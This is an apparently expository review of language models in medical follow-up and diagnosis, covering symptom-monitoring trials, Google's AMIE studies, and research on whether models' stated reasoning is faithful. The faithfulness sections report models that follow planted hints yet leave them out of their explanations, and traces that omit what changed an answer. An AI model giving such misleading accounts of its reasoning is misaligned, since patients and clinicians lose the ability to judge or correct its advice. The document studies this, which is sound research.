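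Of 24,180 questionnaires, 3,019 (12.5%) triggered an alert. Staff reached the patient after 2,559 of these, usually within 48 hours. Of those contacts, 48.5% led to no action and 44.2% were resolved by a phone consultation. In 109 cases the patient was already in hospital. Even with fixed questions and trained staff, the researchers had to revise the alert rules partway through the trial to make them more sensitive and easier to use.

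A 48-hour deadline is reasonable for worsening fatigue but far too slow for appendicitis. If the man's report on Tuesday evening had triggered an alert with that deadline, a nurse could have phoned as late as Thursday evening and still met it. Rules based on severity alone would also have stopped triggering alerts on Wednesday, when his score fell from 7 to 4. An alert for him would need to combine the fever, the spreading soreness and the earlier movement of the pain. *Artificial Intelligence for Patient-Reported Outcomes in Oncology* warns that when a report triggers no alert, clinicians may not look at it until the next appointment.

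With fast-moving illnesses, patients therefore need advice before the alarm is raised. On Monday evening, the chatbot could have told the man to go to hospital if the pain moved to the lower right, became severe or came with a fever. He could then have acted on Tuesday without waiting for anyone to read his message.

### Three visits with AMIE

The most thorough study of a language model managing patients over several visits examines AMIE, a research system from Google. It first appeared in March 2025 as a preprint, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*. *Nature* published the final paper, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* by Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, on 17 June 2026.

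One part of AMIE chats with the patient, and another takes about a minute to write a care plan based on clinical guidelines. Between visits, AMIE keeps a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and the current plan.

The researchers wrote 100 scenarios of three visits each, with new symptoms, test results and responses to treatment at each visit. Patient actors played every scenario twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with one of 21 primary care doctors. Panels of three specialists then rated the plans without knowing whether AMIE or a doctor had written each one.

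| Share of plans rated favourably | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate overall, AMIE | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Appropriate overall, doctors | 72% | 80% | 81% |
| Treatment precise enough, AMIE | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| Treatment precise enough, doctors | 62% | 65% | 67% |

AMIE's plans remained sound as the cases developed, and the doctors didn't score significantly higher on any of the 15 measures of plan quality. This is good evidence that a language model can revise a plan sensibly when a patient returns with new information. AMIE ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now several generations old.

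The size of AMIE's lead over the doctors is harder to interpret. The scenarios followed British guidelines, and AMIE is designed mainly to find and cite guidelines. The doctors worked in Canada and India and may not have known the British ones well, although they could look them up. They also typed their plans into a study form, where they could write "antibiotic" without choosing the drug and dose that a real prescribing system would require.

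The study also tested memory only lightly. The stories covered weeks or months, but the visits were a day or two apart, and the doctors could reread the earlier conversations. Liévin and colleagues think this probably improved the doctors' results. The new information at each visit also stayed close to the main complaint, so neither side had to search through months of unrelated events.

Most importantly for symptom tracking, every patient came back on schedule and reported what had changed, so AMIE was never tested on detecting that someone was getting worse at home.

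A sample plan in the supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* shows how hard it is to write good instructions for the time between visits. The fictional patient has headaches and may have a phaeochromocytoma, a tumour that releases hormones and raises blood pressure. AMIE schedules a follow-up in one to two weeks, recommends blood pressure checks at home, and advises immediate care for severe headaches, palpitations or excessive sweating. But these are typical symptoms of the tumour, and he came in with headaches. He would need to know how much worse his symptoms have to get before he seeks immediate care, or at what blood pressure he should go to hospital.

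In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained a newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, through simulated consultations, rewarding it for good diagnoses, plans and communication. Its score for management reasoning across visits rose from 80.1% to 88.4% on a benchmark derived from the AMIE study. The researchers say that the system still needs testing with real patients.

### What trials in cancer care have shown

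Trials of electronic symptom reporting in cancer care set a higher standard of evidence because they measured what happened to patients. The best-known trial enrolled 766 people with metastatic cancer at a New York hospital between 2007 and 2011. One group reported 12 common symptoms through a website, with weekly reminders, and a nurse got an email whenever a symptom was severe or getting worse. The other group received usual care. According to *Remote Oncology Care*, quality of life improved in 34% of the reporting group and 18% of the usual-care group, while 34% of the reporting group and 41% of the usual-care group visited an emergency department.

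Patients in the reporting group also lived longer. In *Overall Survival Results of a Trial Assessing Patient-Reported Outcomes for Symptom Monitoring*, Basch, Deal and colleagues (2017) found a median survival of 31.2 months in this group, compared with 26.0 months with usual care. They hadn't planned this analysis when they designed the trial, and all the patients came from one specialist centre.

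The survival benefit didn't appear in PRO-TECT, which covered 1,191 patients at 52 practices. *Symptom monitoring with electronic patient-reported outcomes during cancer treatment* (Basch, Schrag and colleagues, 2025) reports a hazard ratio for death of 0.99, meaning the two groups died at practically the same rate. The 95% interval is 0.83 to 1.17, which only just includes the 0.83 found in New York. Patients who reported their symptoms did have fewer emergency visits, averaging 1.02 in a year compared with 1.30 under usual care, and the median time before their physical function declined was 12.6 months instead of 8.5.

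PRO B measured fatigue in 909 patients. After six months, the group with alerts scored 5.4 points lower than the control group on a scale where 3.3 points counts as a noticeable difference. This result may be biased, because patients knew which group they were in and more of the control group dropped out. The alert group was also less tired at the first questionnaire, which came after random assignment, although the analysis adjusted for this.

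In all three trials, trained staff received the alerts. Nurses in the New York trial responded to 77% of them with a specific step, such as advice by phone, a new medicine or a change in chemotherapy dose. The benefits therefore came from reporting and response combined, and the trials don't show that a chatbot would help if it collected symptoms just as well but no one read its reports.

No language-model system appears to have matched these results yet. In their review *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, Jeong, Cha and Suh (2026) describe research on such systems as still limited. Most randomised trials of automated follow-up are early-stage. In *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, Trivedi, Laranjo and colleagues (2025) aimed to find out whether calls after discharge were feasible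 for people with an irregular heartbeat. Sompornpailin, Susiriwatananont and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot trial of ChulaCancer, a chatbot that supports people during chemotherapy.

The heart disease trial with the AI voice calls was larger. During the management period, 86.4% of patients in the intervention group went to follow-up appointments, compared with 72.6% of the control group. But the calls were one part of a bigger programme, and voice systems like this don't necessarily use a language model. Adverse events were about equally common, with 14 in the intervention group and 12 in the control group, too few to show whether the programme made patients safer.

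Language models could also take over some alert sorting. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) describes Sentinel, which uses a language model to judge the urgency of vital signs that patients measure at home. On past data, it detected deterioration more often than individual clinicians who read prepared summaries of the same cases. Its developers next plan to study hospital admissions and deaths by comparing Sentinel's patients with earlier patients instead of assigning people at random. If admissions fell, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was Sentinel or other improvements in care over the same period.

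## Whether a stated explanation shows why the model chose a diagnosis

When a chatbot tells someone that their headache is probably a migraine, it usually adds a reason, such as throbbing pain and discomfort in bright light. That reason is medically sound if the facts are right and support the diagnosis. It is faithful if those facts determined the answer. It is useful if it helps the reader notice when the answer is wrong.

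An explanation can be medically sound without being faithful to why the model chose the diagnosis. Suppose a chatbot diagnoses migraine and cites throbbing pain and discomfort in light, which are real signs of migraine. If the person had also written "I think it's a migraine", and the chatbot would have answered "tension headache" without that sentence, the explanation leaves out what changed the diagnosis. "I chose migraine because you suggested it" would be faithful but medically unsound, and it might do more to send the person to a doctor.

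### What a short rationale can show

Gupta and Pande prompted the model for two or three lines of reasoning with each diagnosis. A doctor could check whether that reasoning is sound, but couldn't learn from it why the model chose the disease. A language model writes its text in order, so a rationale that comes after the diagnosis can't have influenced it. The model writes a rationale to fit the diagnosis it has already given, and it can do that even when the diagnosis is wrong.

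The same thing happens in arithmetic. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model relied partly on a stored pattern for adding numbers of about that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in school. That method is sound, but the explanation left out the stored pattern.

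A model's explanation can match an expert's without showing why the model chose its diagnosis. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored ten models on their diagnoses and on their reasoning, which had to cite the relevant patient data and closely match an expert panel's. The two scores had a correlation of 0.85 across 3,033 combinations of case and model, and the paper concludes that this rules out superficial pattern-matching. The correlation doesn't rule it out, because a model that reached the right disease by any route could then give the textbook reasons and score well on both.

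Tabassum and Kaiser (2025), in *Towards Explainable Conversational AI for Early Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, built a GPT-4o chatbot for 14 conditions that shows users its reasoning, and 17 physicians gave it generally favourable ratings for plausibility and safety. However, physicians can't tell from a plausible explanation what produced the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that researchers have to change something and observe the effect to find that out.

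### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is a more plausible account of why the model chose an answer than an explanation written afterward, because the model writes the trace first. Many researchers assume that the trace shows how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers about chain-of-thought (step-by-step reasoning in text), and 217 of them made central claims that depended on this assumption. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers, though with so few papers the underlying figure could be anywhere from about 26% to 56%.

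Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested whether medical traces keep up with the facts of a question. They changed one detail, such as "reports fever" to "does not report fever", "mild" to "severe", or the patient's age or sex. Then they checked whether the new trace mentioned the change and whether the answer was different. These are the averages for 11 open models:

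| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentioned the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Trace didn't mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The 72.9% that Xu and colleagues emphasise is less worrying than it looks. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and agreed that the original answer was still defensible in nearly all of them, so there was usually no reason for the answer to change. A doctor might not write down an age that made no difference, either. The 16.6% is more troubling, because in those cases the edit changed the answer and the trace didn't show this.

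In a further test, Xu and colleagues damaged the traces by cutting them short, deleting or reordering steps, or replacing a decisive word, and had each model continue from there. Across 14 models, the median change in accuracy was about zero. The models could still read the question and may have worked out the answer again, so this shows only that they didn't need the trace. Xu and colleagues therefore call such traces "decorative" and reserve "unfaithful" for a trace that misdescribes what decided the answer.

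The open models in this study had at most 14 billion parameters, and the commercial ones were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models' traces can affect their answers, since turning on thinking mode roughly halved Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy in Feng and colleagues' test of when to answer. But a trace can affect the answer and still omit other things that affected it.

### Removing one symptom at a time

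Another method ignores what the model writes about itself. The researcher deletes one symptom s from a description X and measures how far the probability of the diagnosis D falls:

ΔP(s) = P(D | X) − P(D | X without s)

Ahmed applied this formula to the tuned Clef-Flash model. In his psoriasis example, the patient has an itchy red rash, cracked skin, occasional bleeding and dry silvery scales that peel off. With the full description, the model gave psoriasis a probability of over 99.99%. Deleting the phrase about silvery scales cut this to 0.12%, while deleting any other symptom changed it by less than 0.001 percentage points. This is good evidence that the answer depended on the scales. But Ahmed tested only four narratives and wrote all of them himself, so they don't show how the model usually behaves.

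His malaria narrative shows the method's main weakness, which is that deleting symptoms one at a time can miss their combined effect. The narrative mentions shaking chills, high fevers, drenching sweats and attacks that return every two days. Deleting any one of these changed the probability of malaria by at most 0.02 points, even though together they are obviously the reason for the diagnosis.

Suppose, for example, that the odds of a disease start at 1 to 100 and each of four independent symptoms multiplies them by ten. With all four symptoms, the odds are 100 to 1, or a probability of 99%. Without one of them, the probability is still 91% and the diagnosis stays the same. Without two, the probability falls to 50%. A researcher who deletes only one symptom at a time would never see the diagnosis change.

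Probabilities near 100% also make real effects look negligible. Deleting the chills lowered the probability of malaria only from 99.98% to 99.96%, but it roughly doubled the combined probability of the other 23 diseases. Measuring the change in the odds would have revealed this.

Researchers can also test whether a model's answer depends on the facts it cites by deleting those facts. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 MedQA questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model supported its answer with up to five steps, and each step quoted the question. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer.

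*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports a similar result, in which 19.2% of the symptoms that models cited drove the answer. In one case, a model's answer depended on the patient's heart anomalies and underactive parathyroid glands, but not on the mother's substance use, which the model had also cited. The paper also found that a model's explanations can be very similar every time without being faithful.

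These low percentages don't mean that the other 80% or 90% of cited facts didn't influence the answers, for the same reason as in the malaria example. Afolabi and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound. They also report that deletions improved answers at a higher rate than they harmed them, but the two rates are based on different sets of questions. ChatGPT-5 originally got 92 questions right and 8 wrong, so its improvement rate is a share of the 8 and its harm rate is a share of the 92. Its overall accuracy fell by two points with the deletions.

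Replacing a decisive fact can be more informative than deleting it. *MedEinst* (2026) uses pairs of cases with the same long list of symptoms. In one pair, the cases differ only in the patient's medical history, which includes a collapsed lung in the first and a blood clot in a deep vein in the second. If a model gives the same diagnosis for both and cites the shared symptoms in support, it has failed to account for the fact that should have decided the case.

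### Reasoning in both directions

Dual-Inf is a system that checks a diagnosis by working backwards from it. In 2025, Zhou, Lin and colleagues, in *Explainable differential diagnosis with dual-inference large language models*, described its four parts:

1. A language model proposes diagnoses from the patient's symptoms.
2. A language model takes each diagnosis and lists the symptoms it typically causes.
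3. Another compares that list with the patient's notes, fills gaps in the explanation and filters out doubtful diagnoses.
4. The doubtful ones go back to the first model, which tries again, for up to five rounds.

For a patient with a headache, the second step would list sudden onset and a stiff neck under haemorrhage. If the notes mention the neck but not the onset, comparing them with the list can show that the onset is missing.

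Three physicians wrote differential diagnoses and explanations for 570 short cases from textbooks and exams. Using GPT-4, the prompting method Dual-Inf produced explanations that matched the physicians' with an accuracy of 0.446, compared with 0.334 for a simpler method. Its diagnostic accuracy was 0.533, compared with 0.472. Clinicians who rated 100 cases mostly gave Dual-Inf's explanations 3 or 4 out of 5 for correctness, and the simpler method's 2 or 3. In 100 cases with faulty output, Dual-Inf made about 8 factual errors, compared with 17 for the simpler method, but 76 of its explanations still left out at least two pieces of evidence.

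All of these measurements concern soundness. Zhou and colleagues didn't delete a cited symptom to see whether the diagnosis stayed the same. The backward check also depends on the model's medical accuracy. If the model wrongly attributes a symptom to a disease, it can make the same mistake in both directions, and the check will confirm it.

Reference disease profiles from outside the model could catch such mistakes. *VeriDx* (2026) checks diagnoses against disease profiles and compares specialists' profiles with ones that a language model extracted. The checks improved GPT-5.5's scores on nearly all of six clinical reasoning measures, so the general approach still helps much newer models, though these scores don't measure faithfulness either.

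### Rules a doctor can read

The system that Fan and colleagues published in May 2026 uses a logic program, rather than the language model, to make the final decision. GPT-4o turns a doctor's note into separate facts, and a second pass checks them against the note. The logic program then applies written rules to those facts.

Their worked example is a 58-year-old smoker who has had chest heaviness for ten days that comes on when he climbs stairs and eases when he rests. A blood test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, is normal. The system gives stable angina a score of 0.72, other causes of chest pain 0.18 and a heart attack 0.10. A cardiologist who finds the pain atypical can reduce its weight, which lowers the angina score to 0.55.

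Once the facts are in place, a doctor can see which rule produced the answer. This explanation is faithful, which a language model's own account isn't guaranteed to be, but the rule may still not be medically sound. The rule for stable angina requires chest pain, exertion, a risk factor and no record of raised troponin. In this programming language, an untested patient also counts as having no record of raised troponin, so the rule would diagnose stable angina in a patient who hasn't had the blood test and might be having a heart attack.

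The final scores have a similar problem. The system multiplies the strength of the best matching rule by how common the disease is. Fan and colleagues expect a strong rule to keep rare, dangerous conditions such as a torn aorta from being overlooked. But a rule applies only if its strength is above 0.4, and the maximum is 1, so a strong match can favour one disease over another by a factor of 2.5 at most. A torn aorta is rarer than common causes of chest pain by a much larger factor. However, a reader can find and correct both flaws in the published rules and formulas, which isn't possible with a chatbot's written explanation.

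On a set of symptom descriptions, the hybrid system diagnosed 44.8% of cases correctly, compared with 39.0% for GPT-4o alone. On hospital records, it scored 57.2% and GPT-4o 53.3%. On patients' questions to an online doctor, which are vaguer, it scored 47.0% and GPT-4o 49.9%. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-written rules can't cover every kind of patient and that the system treats symptoms as static. The system also still depends on GPT-4o to read the note. If GPT-4o misses a symptom, the rules will give a fully traceable explanation based on an incomplete list of symptoms.

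### Planting a hint

Faithfulness is easiest to test when the researcher already knows one of the causes of an answer. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* planted such causes in exam questions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 open models, and the procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that favours a wrong option, such as a Stanford professor's opinion.
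3. Keep only the cases in which the answer moved to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

faithfulness rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint / all influenced answers

The third step matters because a model that ignored the hint has no influence to acknowledge. In the Anthropic study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of influenced answers and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In Young's study, the rate averaged 69.7% and ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with DeepSeek-R1 at 74.8%. Young attributes DeepSeek-R1's higher rate partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Classifying the same traces a second way raised the average to 82.6%. The rate depends heavily on how it is measured, so a single figure for a model means little.

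Models acknowledged the hint in 79.4% of cases when it was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, in 53.9% when it was presented as the professor's opinion, and in 35.5% when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer. The last two are much closer to what happens in a consultation, where patients quote their doctors and a chatbot's earlier diagnosis stays in the conversation while it writes the next one.

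Patients who read only the final answer are also less likely than researchers to see the model acknowledge the hint. A keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the admission, but final answers may leave it out because they are much shorter than traces.

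Young's questions covered many subjects. Afolabi and colleagues added hints, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B," to the 100 medical questions from their deletion test.

| Wrong hint | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the hinted option | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Loss of accuracy, in points | 65 | 69 | 74 |
| Explanation mentioned the hint | almost never | 51% | almost never |

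A statement that option B is correct reads like an instruction, so the first two rows probably overstate how easily a patient could mislead these models. GPT-5-mini followed the clinicians' wrong advice far less often in *ROUNDS*. The results in the third row are harder to excuse, because an explanation that gives only medical reasons misleads the reader when a hint has changed the answer. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time and still followed it more often than ChatGPT-5 did, so mentioning a hint doesn't stop a model from following it.

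Barez and colleagues describe tests in which GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 tended to choose whichever position had held the correct option in the examples, though their explanations never mentioned it. Afolabi and colleagues found little sign of this bias in three models from 2025, which wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases when B was the correct option in every example. Current leading models could be more or less prone to it.

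*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to look again at a rash it had passed over. If the rash then decided the answer, a trace that gave the rash as the reason would be correct. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. But a reader who knew about the professor's opinion would still judge the advice differently.

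The tests can also make a model's explanations look more faithful than they are. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) explains that researchers plant cues because a model's full internal reasoning may be too complex to establish. A model that mentions every planted cue could still leave out other influences on its answer.

### Whether stated confidence can be trusted

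A stated confidence is a small explanation in itself, because it tells the reader how much the evidence should count. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right:

P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p

To measure this, researchers usually group answers by confidence and average the gaps. If group b contains n_b of the N answers, the expected calibration error is

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | accuracy in b − average confidence in b |

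Here is an invented model that has made 100 diagnoses:

| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Correct | Actual rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 15 |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 5 |
| 50% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 10 |

The error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 11.5 points. Most of it comes from the top row, where the model gives 12 of the 60 patients a wrong diagnosis with 95% confidence. Even a model with a low error can give confidence scores that don't help separate right answers from wrong ones. This model is right 75% of the time, so it would have zero error if it gave every answer 75% confidence, but the scores would all be the same.

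Several results already described point to overconfidence. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least eight of its twelve wrong answers in Gupta and Pande's test with high confidence, and Chain of Diagnosis got 65.3% of cases right when it was set to stop once its confidence passed 70%. Without the silvery scales, Ahmed's example describes only an itchy, cracked rash that sometimes bleeds. A clinician would probably consider several diseases, but Clef-Flash gave impetigo a probability of 99.59%. Ahmed notes that nobody has checked the model's calibration. With one clause removed from his arthritis example, the model gave more reasonable probabilities of 39% for a neck disorder and 37% for a drug reaction.

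In a conversation, confidence should also change sensibly. Before an answer a arrives, the probability of a disease should equal the average of the probabilities it could have afterwards:

P(D) = Σ P(a) P(D | a)

In the invented headache example, answering yes about sudden onset raises the probability of a haemorrhage to 24%, and answering no lowers it to about 0.1%. Since 3.75% of patients answer yes, the average probability is still 1%. If a chatbot's estimates rose on average after this question across many such patients, either its earlier estimates were too low or its later ones were too high.

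Confidence in the leading diagnosis should tend to rise as useful facts arrive, but only as fast as accuracy does. Zhu and Wu's system failed a rough version of this test, because it grew more confident while its answers barely improved. For an individual patient, confidence should sometimes drop. In the example, when the patient reports sudden onset, the probability of the most likely diagnosis falls from 70% to 39%, and a chatbot that became more certain at that point would be dangerous.

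*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* lists one benchmark, SCT-Bench, that compares shifts in models' beliefs with shifts in expert panels' beliefs. The paper found no way to score uncertainty that has to change as a patient's record grows. A running list of possible diagnoses, like AMIE's, would provide the data for such a test if it included probabilities.

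### Whether readers catch the mistakes

Even a sound and faithful explanation may not help its reader. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten members of the public rate the three models' replies to 30 medical questions from Reddit. The physicians saw clear differences in quality and ranked ChatGPT-5 highest on accuracy, completeness and judgement of urgency. The lay raters scored all three models about equally, and they tended to find ChatGPT-5's replies harder to understand when the physicians rated those replies as more accurate and complete.

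The physicians flagged very few invented facts, so there were few obvious errors to catch. *CLExEval* (2026) made errors more common by hiding more and more of each case. It collected 5,600 expert annotations and found that explanations could remain persuasive as the diagnoses got worse. Language models were also poor judges. On a set of answers that people had confirmed were wrong, one model approved every answer for which it gave a valid score. Automated ratings of explanations, including GPT-4o's ratings of Dual-Inf and of Fan and colleagues' system, therefore deserve some suspicion.

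Ratings don't reveal what a doctor or patient would have done without the explanation. To measure over-reliance, a trial would randomly assign readers to advice with or without an explanation and count how often they accept right and wrong advice. With invented numbers for 1,000 cases, and assuming that readers who reject the advice are right half the time, the result might be:

| | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
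|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 720 of 900 | 810 of 900 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Final decisions that are right | 835 | 870 |

The explanation leads to 35 more correct decisions overall, but it also leads readers to accept 20 more pieces of wrong advice. If that advice is to stay at home with a haemorrhage, the explanation does more harm than good, even though it raises average accuracy.

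With an accurate system, a trial of 50 ordinary cases would contain only about five errors, too few to detect this effect. Researchers therefore need to include deliberately wrong advice, explained as fluently as the rest. Afolabi and colleagues' ratings and *CLExEval*'s annotations can't show whether explanations increase over-reliance, because they measure how people judge a reply, not how it changes their decisions. The Oxford trial measured decisions but didn't compare replies with and without explanations.

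### Testing or explaining

Some researchers would rather put effort into testing diagnostic systems than into explaining their outputs. Afolabi and colleagues cite a 2021 article by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, who call current approaches to explainable AI in health care a "false hope" in its title. Doctors recommend paracetamol for headaches because trials have established its effects, even though researchers still debate how it works. On this view, a diagnostic system that performs well in careful tests doesn't need to provide explanations, and a persuasive explanation may only make people trust it too much.

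The usual reply is that a test measures average accuracy, while a doctor has one patient, who may not resemble the people in the test. A model may also do well for a bad reason, such as having learned to follow the referring doctor's opinion whenever a note contains one. It would score well at a hospital where those opinions are usually right, and the weakness would appear only when someone used it elsewhere or without a referral.

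That is a good argument for finding out what a model relies on, but a weaker one for prompting it to explain its answers. Deleting the referring doctor's opinion and running the cases again would expose the problem, whatever explanation the model gave. This experiment would also test performance, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Barez and colleagues take a middle position, keeping reasoning traces for communication and monitoring but requiring separate evidence of faithfulness before anyone treats a trace as the explanation for an answer.

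For patients, how the model works internally may matter less than which conditions would change its advice. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) treats identifying those conditions as a separate ability, since a model can cite the right facts for its answer without identifying a realistic change that would call for a different one. A chatbot could tell the person with the headache, "This advice assumes that the pain built up over hours. If it peaked within a minute, go to the emergency department now." The person can check that assumption without medical knowledge, and a researcher can change the onset in the message to see whether the advice changes.

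## What supervised use with real patients has shown

Google's AMIE, which wrote sound care plans over three visits in Liévin and colleagues' study, started out as a diagnostic chatbot. Its first large test was *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* by Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2025. Patient actors played 159 scenarios by text chat, once with AMIE and once with one of 20 primary care doctors. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures of consultation quality. However, the doctors don't usually see patients by text chat, and the actors weren't ill.

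A Boston clinic has since let AMIE question people with real complaints. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) describe 100 adults who each chatted with AMIE, with a doctor watching, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Google and the clinic's hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, released the preprint in March 2026, and *The Lancet* published it in October. The study is the best evidence so far that a language model can take a patient's history and produce a sensible list of diagnoses.

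### How AMIE questions a patient

In Boston, AMIE ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 with no extra medical training. Halfway through, the researchers switched to a faster version of the model. AMIE interviewed patients by following a set of instructions, which the developers refined using feedback from clinicians and practice conversations with simulated patients. In the background, AMIE keeps a running summary of the patient, a differential diagnosis, a list of missing information and a draft plan.

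The conversation has five phases:

1. AMIE asks for basic details and the main complaint.
2. It takes a history, choosing each question from its current hypotheses and the gaps in its information.
3. It asks questions that could separate the remaining diagnoses, then summarises what it has understood and invites corrections.
4. It offers possible diagnoses as topics to raise with the doctor, along with next steps if the patient wants them.
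5. It answers the patient's questions and sometimes revises its assessment.

This design withholds the diagnosis until phase four, which avoids the early answers that made models much less accurate in MINT. The summary in phase three also lets patients catch misunderstandings. For example, a woman who reads that her headache "came on gradually" can reply that it came on in ten seconds.

The clinic's doctor received the transcript and a summary before the appointment. AMIE also wrote a full management plan, but the researchers kept it for later comparison and showed it to neither the patient nor the doctor.

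### A doctor on every call

Patients shared their screens on a video call while a supervising doctor followed the chat with camera and microphone off. Seven internal medicine physicians took turns in this role. They had instructions to stop the chat for any of four reasons:

- an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or someone else
- serious distress caused by the chat
- a potential for clinical harm
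- a request from the patient to stop

Afterwards the supervisor talked to the patient on the same call, dealt with any worries and corrected AMIE's mistakes. The researchers paused recruitment after the first ten patients to review all the data, and did not change the protocol.

The debrief made the study safer but also made its surveys harder to interpret. Patients had a significantly better opinion of AI after the chat than before it, and they still did after their appointment. But they filled in the second survey after talking to the supervisor, so talking to a friendly doctor who answered their questions may explain part of the improvement.

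### No stops, but some corrections

The supervisors didn't stop any of the 100 chats. According to the preprint, they made remarks to patients three times. One supervisor asked about symptoms and ruled out a possible emergency. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming.

Press reports on the *Lancet* version give a higher count. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports one hallucination and five chats to which someone added clinical information. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the physicians corrected or added to "as many as six" chats. The hallucination is probably the misplaced operation, and the five additions probably include the other two remarks in the preprint. That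 would leave up to three additions not counted in the preprint, perhaps because the published version used a broader definition.

Six of 98 is 6.1%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 13%. What the supervisors added matters more than the exact count. In at least one case, the supervisor had to clarify advice about when to go to hospital, which is one of the most important things a patient can take away from a consultation. So although the supervisors stopped none of the chats, the chats might have gone less well without a doctor. The researchers write in *The Lancet* that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

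Hits Radio reports that a clinic doctor later rated one chat "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer and made the patient anxious. This kind of harm is hard to avoid altogether. Listing every serious possibility will frighten some people who turn out to be fine, but omitting cancer to spare them would occasionally delay someone's treatment.

### The rule of three

A run of 100 chats without a stop could be partly luck. If each chat independently has a probability p of needing a stop, the chance of seeing none in n chats is

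(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest rate still reasonably compatible with no events is the one that would produce none only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 100 chats, it gives an upper limit of about 3%.

| True rate of stops | Chance of seeing none in 100 chats |
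|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 3% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.6% |

The Boston result makes a stop rate of 5% very unlikely, but a rate of 1% would often produce no stops in a study of that size. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study. If all of those patients had used AMIE, a 1% rate would have meant about 15 stops and a 3% rate about 44. Researchers would need about 3,000 consecutive chats without a stop to bring the upper limit on the rate down to one in 1,000.

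The calculation also assumes that supervisors recognise every chat that should be stopped. If they recognised only half, the upper limit would be about 6%. The limit also applies only to patients like those in the study. About 38 of them said they were 50 or older, so the limit for that age group alone is nearly 8%.

The Boston study doesn't show how often AMIE would miss an emergency, because clinic staff had already screened out people who needed emergency care and nobody in the study turned out to need it. In simulation, Verily's assistant rated too many urgent cases as less urgent than they were, and the Boston results don't show whether AMIE would do better.

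### How often the diagnosis was on the list

Three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's output reviewed the records eight weeks after each appointment and settled on a final diagnosis. Two of them then compared that diagnosis with AMIE's list. Two patients missed their appointments, which left 98 cases.

| Length of list considered | Cases with the final diagnosis | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis only | 55 | 56% |
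| First three | 73 | 74% |
| First five | 83 | 85% |
| First seven | 88 | 90% |

No further matches appeared below the seventh diagnosis on the list. Of the 88 matches, 80 were the actual diagnosis and 8 were very close to it. With 98 cases, the 95% interval for the match rate is about 46% to 66% counting only the first diagnosis and 82% to 94% counting the first seven.

AMIE's top-1 accuracy was 56%, compared with exam scores above 90%, but it had only what patients typed and couldn't see their medical records. Its first three diagnoses included the right one in about three-quarters of cases, which is a good result for a chat that takes place before anyone has examined the patient.

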